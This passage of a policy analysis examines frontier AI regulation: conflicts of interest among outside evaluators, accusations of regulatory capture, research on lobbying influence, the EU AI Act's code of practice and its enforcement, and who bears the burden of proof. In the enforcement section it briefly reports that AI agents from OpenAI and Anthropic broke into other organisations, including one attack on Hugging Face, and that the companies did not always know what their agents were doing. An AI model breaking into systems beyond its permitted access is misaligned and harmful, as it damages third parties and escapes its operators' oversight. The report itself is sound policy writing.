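Gomez compares AI companies' outside evaluators with credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three agencies for its capital rules but published no criteria for recognising others. Companies paid the agencies to rate their bonds. Twenty-five years later there were still three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez omits that the Commission admitted a few more agencies in between, which then merged,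 but he is right about the conflict of interest. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, makes the same comparison and would prefer evaluators more like Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail.

Anthropic had anticipated some of this in June. In its framework, it suggests paying evaluators from a common fund, having the government rate them, and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random. These measures would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient evaluator. But Anthropic also suggests licences for evaluators, which could repeat the Commission's mistake if the agency never explained how to get one. Anthropic has also reportedly agreed to pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, which is close to the arrangement Gomez criticises.

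The cartel charge is strongest against private agreements. Amodei had written that, for antitrust reasons, it would help if the government mediated or enabled talks between laboratories about pacing. Gomez told an investment summit that this should raise red flags (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). If competitors meet to decide how fast each will improve its products, customers may suffer even if the competitors are all sincere.

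The charge is weaker against a law, which legislators debate in public and courts can review. Amodei called regulation the most effective way to slow development, because it covers companies that would not cooperate voluntarily. The charge is stronger against OpenAI's November proposal, because it calls for shared standards but does not say who would impose them. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) mentions a bipartisan Senate bill that would create an antitrust exemption for sharing information about threats. That exemption would be much narrower than permission for companies to agree on how fast to develop AI.

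Cohere has an interest here too, because it sells models to banks, telecoms companies and defence ministries, which might prefer a supplier with an official evaluation. But its position has been fairly consistent. In Axios' *Cohere CEO good regulation will make for better business* (2023), Gomez welcomed government regulation but thought companies like his needed different rules from those for consumer products.

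### The interests of investors and donors

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, also accused Amodei of wanting a cartel. Critics suspect Anthropic because it has an interest in regulation, but venture capitalists like Sacks have one too, since rules can reduce the value of a fund's holdings. Some rules could also benefit investors. Andreessen Horowitz reportedly has a stake in OpenAI, which would gain value if a rule protected OpenAI from competition. But most venture holdings are smaller companies, so investors probably have more to lose than to gain from such a rule.

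Yandle's account fits the opponents of regulation as well as its supporters. Academics and open-source programmers defend open weights because they value scientific freedom, while Nvidia profits when people buy chips to run open-weight models. Corporate support, whether from Nvidia for open weights or from Anthropic for regulation, does not make the academics or the safety groups wrong.

Townhall's opinion piece *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) traces the funding of those groups. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two early investors in Anthropic, are also major donors to AI safety work. The article claims that Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on that work, and concludes that Anthropic's owners are funding the campaign to regulate Anthropic. It also says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Anthropic's 2021 announcement named Tallinn as the leader and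 Moskovitz as a participant.

Officials should know about the overlap, but it does not show that the donors give to raise the value of their shares. Both men were funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic was founded in 2021. They are at least as likely to have invested in Anthropic because they already feared AI and wanted a cautious developer to succeed. Their shares could also fall if Congress gave someone the power to halt Anthropic's models.

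METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack and now has researchers inside Anthropic, is a harder case. Sacks says that Anthropic's investors and staff are "intertwined" with it. The American Conservative reports that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. That avoids the rating agencies' problem of being paid by the companies they assess, but friendships, former colleagues and shared donors can also create conflicts. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to disclose their funding, shareholdings and conflicts of interest. If Congress adopts that rule, officials can apply it to METR and decide whether these ties disqualify it.

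ARI also presents itself as independent of industry, according to Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024). The coalition behind its Senate letter seems unlikely to have been a front for Anthropic. It extended well beyond the usual AI safety groups to include Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. It also asked for government-set standards, whereas Anthropic's June framework would have let each developer write its own safety plan, subject to later checks.

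Critics on the left worry about donors for a different reason. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that philanthropic and official interest in existential risk brought governments closer to the industry. Most of the resulting efforts were voluntary, and companies such as Scale AI helped set the testing standards. That criticism applies better to the testing institutes of 2023 to 2025 than to the September letter, whose signatories wanted to end reliance on voluntary promises.

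### Four tests of self-interest

Nobody can read a company's motives from its policy papers, but four questions help to show whether a proposal is designed to serve the company that made it:

- Who would bear the cost?
- Who would be exempt?
- Did the company ask for the same thing before it became a leader?
- Does it accept duties that it does not already meet?

Amodei's proposed waiting period would mainly burden the leading companies. It could last up to three months, which is a long time when competitors are four to seven months behind, although a company could use its new model for safety work in the meantime. He also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, which would put much of the burden on Nvidia and Chinese developers. Anthropic would gain from these controls because cheap Chinese models put pressure on its prices.

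Large open-weight developers would have the most reason to complain about Anthropic's framework. In extreme cases, an agency could order a company to restrict access to a model it had already deployed, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. This would favour closed laboratories, but so would almost any rule that let officials withdraw a dangerous model, because releasing weights is irreversible.

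Start-ups would mostly be exempt. If approval depended on a model's size, companies below the threshold would not need it. Townhall gets this backwards when it argues that Anthropic would clear the threshold and start-ups would not. Under Anthropic's framework, a growing start-up would take on the duties only when it also passed the revenue or spending test. Google's plan is harder on small companies in this respect, because any company that had developed a frontier model would have to join FARO, whatever its revenue.

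The record of past requests is mixed. Amodei recommended a testing and auditing regime to the Senate in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller. The following year the company asked California to drop a proposed regulator, and in 2025 it asked Congress only for transparency. Anthropic could say that the evidence of danger had grown by 2026, but its lead over most competitors had also grown.

OpenAI was already a leading AI company when it published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested that laboratories might agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year, and that an international authority might inspect and audit the most powerful systems. OpenAI wanted smaller companies and open-source projects to remain free of licences and audits. In 2025, it asked the White House for voluntary testing and the preemption of state laws. Its 2026 proposals therefore partly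 return to an earlier position that it had dropped.

In June 2025 Anthropic was asking for regulation that would require little beyond what it already did. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei wanted a national requirement to disclose safety policies, and said that Anthropic already published such information. Such a law would mainly have stopped companies from abandoning existing practices, which is useful but would have required little change from them.

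The 2026 requests go further. Anthropic is testing a 14-day waiting period, while the law Amodei proposes would require one four to six times as long. He also wants companies to remain liable for damage caused by their carelessness even if they followed every AI rule. Anthropic's June framework had already ruled out immunity for companies that comply when Townhall complained in September that Amodei's essay said nothing about liability.

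Anthropic has also taken on some of the burden in advance by postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and moving dozens of technical staff to safety and related work. Still, *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing top models that autumn, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

Anthropic had only just listed on Nasdaq, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests. Its shares rose 5 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), but one day's trading in a new and volatile stock is weak evidence of whether caution is good for business.

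Google accepts fewer new obligations. It says that most frontier laboratories already have the safety frameworks it wants to require, so the main additions would be the certificates and confidential audits. On these tests, Google's and OpenAI's plans would each constrain the company proposing them less than Anthropic's plan would constrain Anthropic. The charge that Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture is weakest on the duties it wants to place on itself, and more plausible on open-weight models and Chinese competition.

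### Federal bills after the midterm elections

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and several bills from 2026 are likely to return. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Trahan may advance the FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. It would leave stricter state laws in place, so Illinois could probably keep its annual audits.

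Other members of Congress want broader regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, calls in its roadmap for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Some executives outside the leading laboratories therefore also support that power.

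A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has more than two dozen members from both parties. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. That would give Congress information quickly, but much of it might come from the company responsible. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposed would be a useful second source if the law let them speak to Congress without the company's permission.

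The Democrats' majorities are too small to override a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of each house. They hold at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, so any federal law on frontier AI will need either President Trump's consent or many Republican votes. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and those states can pass their own laws while Congress negotiates.

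## Whether industry submissions change the outcome

Companies, investors and campaign groups will send Congress more evidence when it returns to its bills on frontier AI in 2027. Officials rarely explain which submission persuaded them, so it is hard to tell how much such evidence changes a law.

### How researchers measure influence

The simplest method is to compare requests with outcomes, as IAPP did for the AI Action Plan. But as the plan showed, a match doesn't prove that the request caused the outcome. Suppose a company makes ten requests and the government grants seven. If officials would have granted six of them anyway, the company changed one decision but would be credited with seven. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns aimed at American agencies, also suggests that groups may decide whether to mobilise people partly on how likely they think they are to win.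 A high success rate may therefore reflect a group's skill at predicting which campaigns will succeed.

Researchers can also look for wording that a final text shares with a submission. This works best with unusual phrases. It misses suggestions that officials adopted but reworded, and two documents may share a phrase because both copied it from a third.

Comparing successive drafts shows when a clause changed, which narrows down the possible causes. But several respondents and politicians may have wanted the same change at the same time, and the comparison can't show what happened before the first draft. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Yackee (2014) studied the off-the-record conversations that lobbyists have with American regulators before an agency proposes a rule. Lobbyists may use these conversations to shape a proposal or to keep it off the agenda, in which case there are no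 drafts to compare.

Interviews can uncover private meetings and the reasons behind a decision. However, officials may forget, or prefer to believe that good evidence persuaded them, and they cannot know for certain what they would have done if a company had stayed silent.

### Business comments in American rulemaking

The best-known evidence that business comments matter comes from Yackee and Yackee (2006), who analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules, and that this influence grew as business's share of the comments on a rule rose.

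This does not prove that agencies favour business for its own sake, because companies may simply send more useful comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. If an agency corrects an error because a company pointed it out, the company has influenced the agency, but the public may be better off.

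*Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006), another study, covering 40 rules and 1,444 comments, found that attention from Congress limited the influence of interest groups, while attention from the President did not. Congress watches frontier AI closely, so comments may have less effect on frontier AI rules than on an obscure rule about workplace equipment.

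Lobbyists get another chance to change a rule when the White House budget office reviews it. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had.

An agency that cites a comment does not necessarily agree with it. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Love argues that agencies cite comments they reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, to protect themselves in court. By the same logic, the footnotes citing Andreessen Horowitz in the House of Lords report are poor evidence that the firm changed the committee's mind.

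### Grants to charities that then comment

Officials often give more weight to a claim when several independent groups make it. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018), in *Hall of Mirrors*, investigated whether the groups really are independent. They matched comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with records of grants from companies' charitable foundations to non-profits, and found three patterns:

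- Shortly after receiving a grant from a company, a non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company.
- Its comments resembled the company's more than other non-profits' comments on the same rule did.
- When a company's recent grantees also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comments.

The researchers checked that comments with similar wording did not express opposite opinions. They concluded that companies use grants strategically. Companies might instead give money to charities that already agree with them, though the timing of the comments makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. A company might also choose its grantees because it knows a rule on their subject is coming.

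An official who reads a company's comment and similar ones from five charities it funds may count six independent opinions where there are only one or two. Chicago Booth, the business school where some of the research took place, calls such grants "virtually undetectable" to civil servants without detailed data. The study did not cover AI, but an agency could ask everyone who comments on a rule on frontier AI to name their main funders. That should include the safety groups, since several share donors and an official may also mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

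### Studies of consultations on AI

Tran and colleagues carried out the largest study of AI consultations so far. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 consultations by ten American agencies and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, duplicates and unreadable files. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as companies did in comments of the same length. Companies mostly cited websites, and universities cited research papers at about eight times the companies' rate. One would expect the opposite if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material.

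The researchers measured what commenters supplied, not what officials did with it, so these results do not show that companies have little influence. A company's best evidence may also be its own testing data or legal bills, which would count as a citation only if the company linked to a document. Trade associations, which speak for many of the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies did, so a company can leave the detailed legal argument to its association.

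Many respondents cited their own work. Of 779 organisations, 38 accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, including 13 civil society groups and ten companies. When companies cited their own research, 64 per cent of the papers had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 49 per cent for civil society groups and 39 per cent for universities. Unreviewed papers can be right, but officials may need help to check them.

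The interviews by Wei and colleagues give a better idea of what happens outside consultations. Fifteen of their 17 experts named agenda-setting as a way for industry to influence policy, and 13 named advocacy. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials consider and which options they take seriously, so it largely happens before officials request comments. The opinions of 17 experts cannot establish how often industry succeeds in influencing policy.

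In a British consultation on copyright and AI, the government said at the start that it preferred to let developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Only 3 per cent of respondents supported this option, and they were "particularly concentrated among AI developers and large technology companies", according to a government progress report quoted in *Dream machine* (2026). The share of supportive comments was a poor measure of these companies' influence, because the government already favoured their position when the consultation began.

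*Lost in Translation* (2025) compared AI consultations in three countries and found that who took part varied widely, depending on each government's outreach and the design of its consultation. In Australia, individuals made up 36 per cent of respondents and companies 24 per cent. The study concluded that policymakers were not really listening to citizens' concerns.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the AI Act

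The European Union offers better evidence than these studies because it published several versions of its rules. In June 2023 the European Parliament wanted binding duties on all developers of "foundation models" (its term for general models that other companies build on), including developers who released their models under open-source licences. That November, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed this and proposed codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first.

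Two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied for lighter rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. Aleph Alpha had just announced a large investment from companies including SAP and Bosch. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued that the law should regulate products that use AI, not the underlying models.

| Stage | Duties on model developers | Open-source models |
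|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, June 2023 | Binding for all foundation models | No exemption from these duties |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Codes of conduct, without penalties at first | – |
| AI Act, 2024 | Binding for all general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk | Exempt from two documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk |

The start-ups lost on their main demand, since the Act regulates models directly and provides for fines. But they gained from lighter duties for most models and a partial exemption for open ones. The exemption applies only if the developer also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Developers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Models above the Act's compute threshold get no exemption.

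It is hard to tell how much of this the start-ups caused. GitHub, Hugging Face and Creative Commons had also asked for better treatment of open-source developers. The French and German governments wanted successful AI companies of their own, so they may have needed little persuading. Cédric O's role shows that Mistral had good access to the French government, but it also suggests that the company and the government already held similar views.

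Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) emphasises American companies instead. The campaign group used internal documents to argue that large technology companies had disproportionate access to senior officials, and that major member states supported their push to weaken the rules. In February 2024, a few weeks before the Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included an investment. The deal weakened the argument that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence from American companies, but it does not show that Mistral had lobbied on Microsoft's behalf.

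### The code of practice from draft to draft

The chairs who wrote the code of practice published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with LobbyControl, compares the second and third drafts with confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft lobbied member states. The table adds the final text to this comparison.

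| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | Optional unless the risk is foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities | Not one of the four risks that all developers must assess, but an example to consider when looking for others |
| Training data obtained from others | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information | No separate measure |
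| Output that infringes copyright | A ban on infringing uses of the model | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Proportionate technical safeguards, and a ban on infringing uses in the terms of use |

Google and Microsoft asked the EU to make discrimination an optional risk, and the next draft did so. This is some of the best evidence of influence in any of these consultations, because the request was specific and the timing fits. The two companies also used identical wording, which Corporate Europe Observatory takes as proof that they coordinated. They might both have copied a trade association's text, but either way their opinions were not independent.

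The chairs had a legal reason for the change, however. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, whereas small models can discriminate too. But the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination when it discusses systemic risk. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act thought the drafters had gone too far. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that Brando Benifei and others wrote to the Commission in March expressing "grave concern". *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) reports their complaint that assessing several systemic risks had "suddenly become entirely voluntary".

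Besides the pressure from companies, the US government's Mission to the EU sent a letter objecting to the code, and the Commission itself had promised to cut red tape. Comparing drafts cannot show how much each of these contributed to the changes.

Not every change favoured the companies. The final code is stricter on infringing output than the third draft. Developers also pushed back against outside evaluation, but the final code requires it for the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or its developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. An insider told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted outside evaluation much less than the copyright measures.

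A member of the European Parliament later complained that the code allows exceptions to the Act's requirement that developers keep information on the energy they use to develop a model. The European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She has asked the Commission to clarify the matter.

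### Access to the drafters

The campaigners focused their complaint about privileged access on the workshops for model developers. Nearly half of the companies on the reported list were American. The other 350 or so organisations took part mainly in large online meetings, where they could submit questions beforehand, vote for others' questions and react with emojis, but could not unmute themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the organisers never sent them minutes of the developers' workshops.

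Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said officials at the workshop told the groups that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest.

Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but a company that can discuss a clause with the person drafting it has little need for a majority to influence the text.

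Campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the Commission run the process. One, Wavestone, had won an award as a Microsoft partner, and another belonged to Accenture, which sells services based on AI models. The third was a Brussels think tank whose paying members included large technology companies. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising hundreds of comments can affect which ones the drafters notice, though nobody has shown that these consultants did so unfairly. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties were not illegal but might be problematic.

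The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That claim is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops for developers. A better defence would have been that the Act lets the Commission invite developers to help draw up the code, and that it chose to include hundreds of other organisations as well.

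### Who signed the code

Signing was voluntary, and some developers threatened during the drafting not to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would refuse unless the text changed significantly, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative thought the drafters wanted to give the companies just enough to get them to sign.

Most major AI developers signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

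Meta therefore got some of the changes it wanted and still did not sign. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show compliance in some other way. If the chairs weakened a clause to win Meta's signature, they failed, though the same change may have helped persuade Google to sign. A drafter who expects most companies to sign anyway, because signing makes compliance easier, can concede less.

### Enforcement in late 2026

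A rule that survives industry lobbying may still have little effect if nobody enforces it. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

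The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. The second set suggests the companies' resistance on copyright continued after the drafting ended.

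In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the requests concerned the summer's incidents, in which the companies' agents broke into other organisations, and that officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, presumably in part because OpenAI had not released the model that attacked Hugging Face, and many of the Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the European market. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

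On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models caused them, how many affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give officials the full picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing and that a formal investigation was possible.

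Several European safety groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers say about their own models, for example about computing power and test results. In an open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they point out that the strictest duties depend on these claims. Some of these groups also tried to influence the code, but their point holds regardless of their other aims. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may help it learn what a company has left out.

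### The burden of proof

Officials who read the same submissions can reach opposite decisions if they disagree about who has to prove what. Suppose a safety rule would cost $50 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage if a model turned out to be dangerous, and the best estimate from all the evidence is a 2 per cent chance of danger. On that estimate the rule is worth its cost, because the chance of danger only has to be above 0.5 per cent.

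An agency that acts only when danger is more likely than not would not apply the rule to the model. An agency that requires the developer to show that the chance of danger is below 0.1 per cent would apply it, as would one that compares costs and benefits. None of the three would change its decision if another submission moved the estimate from 2 per cent to 1 or 4 per cent. In such cases the burden of proof affects the decision more than the evidence does, so a lobbyist would gain more by arguing about the burden.

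Evidence on AI is often open to interpretation. For example, the biology trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from AI on the core tasks but could not rule out a modest one. Officials who want proof of harm will read this as a reason not to act, but it will not reassure those who want proof of safety.

Governments and proposed bills differ on who bears the burden of proof. NTIA and Governor Newsom put it on people who wanted restrictions, and Anthropic's draft bill would put it on the Commerce Department. SB 1047 would have put much of it on developers, as the EU does by presuming that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk.

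Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review supported by 30 governments. If officials act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for stronger evidence, AI may advance so fast that society is unprepared when the danger appears. According to the report, officials can reduce the dilemma by deciding in advance which evidence will trigger which measure, as NTIA recommended, or by requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before a release.

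Placing the burden of proof on either officials or developers has drawbacks. If officials have to prove harm, developers that suspect a problem have a reason not to test for it, because the results could be used against them. Their lobbyists only need to raise doubts, which may be one reason companies cite so few sources in their comments. If developers have to prove safety, they have a reason to test, but nobody can prove that a general model is safe in every situation. Unless officials specify what counts as enough evidence, the requirement could amount to a ban, and large companies would find it easier to meet than small ones.

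California's expert group took a middle position in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It argued that evidence should include modelling, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries, as well as harm that has already happened. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode. The group also cited the history of tobacco, where companies knew more about the risks than the public did. The transparency rules it favoured would produce evidence without first requiring officials to decide how dangerous the models are.

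The group handled its own consultation fairly openly too. It received over 60 submissions on its draft, and academics, industry and civil society each contributed at least a quarter of them. The final report summarised the criticisms and explained how the group had used them. But the group had promised not to name the respondents, so readers can see which arguments led to changes but not who made them. Anonymity protects people who might not want to criticise an employer or funder in public, but makes it harder to check whether one industry or group of donors had an unusual influence.
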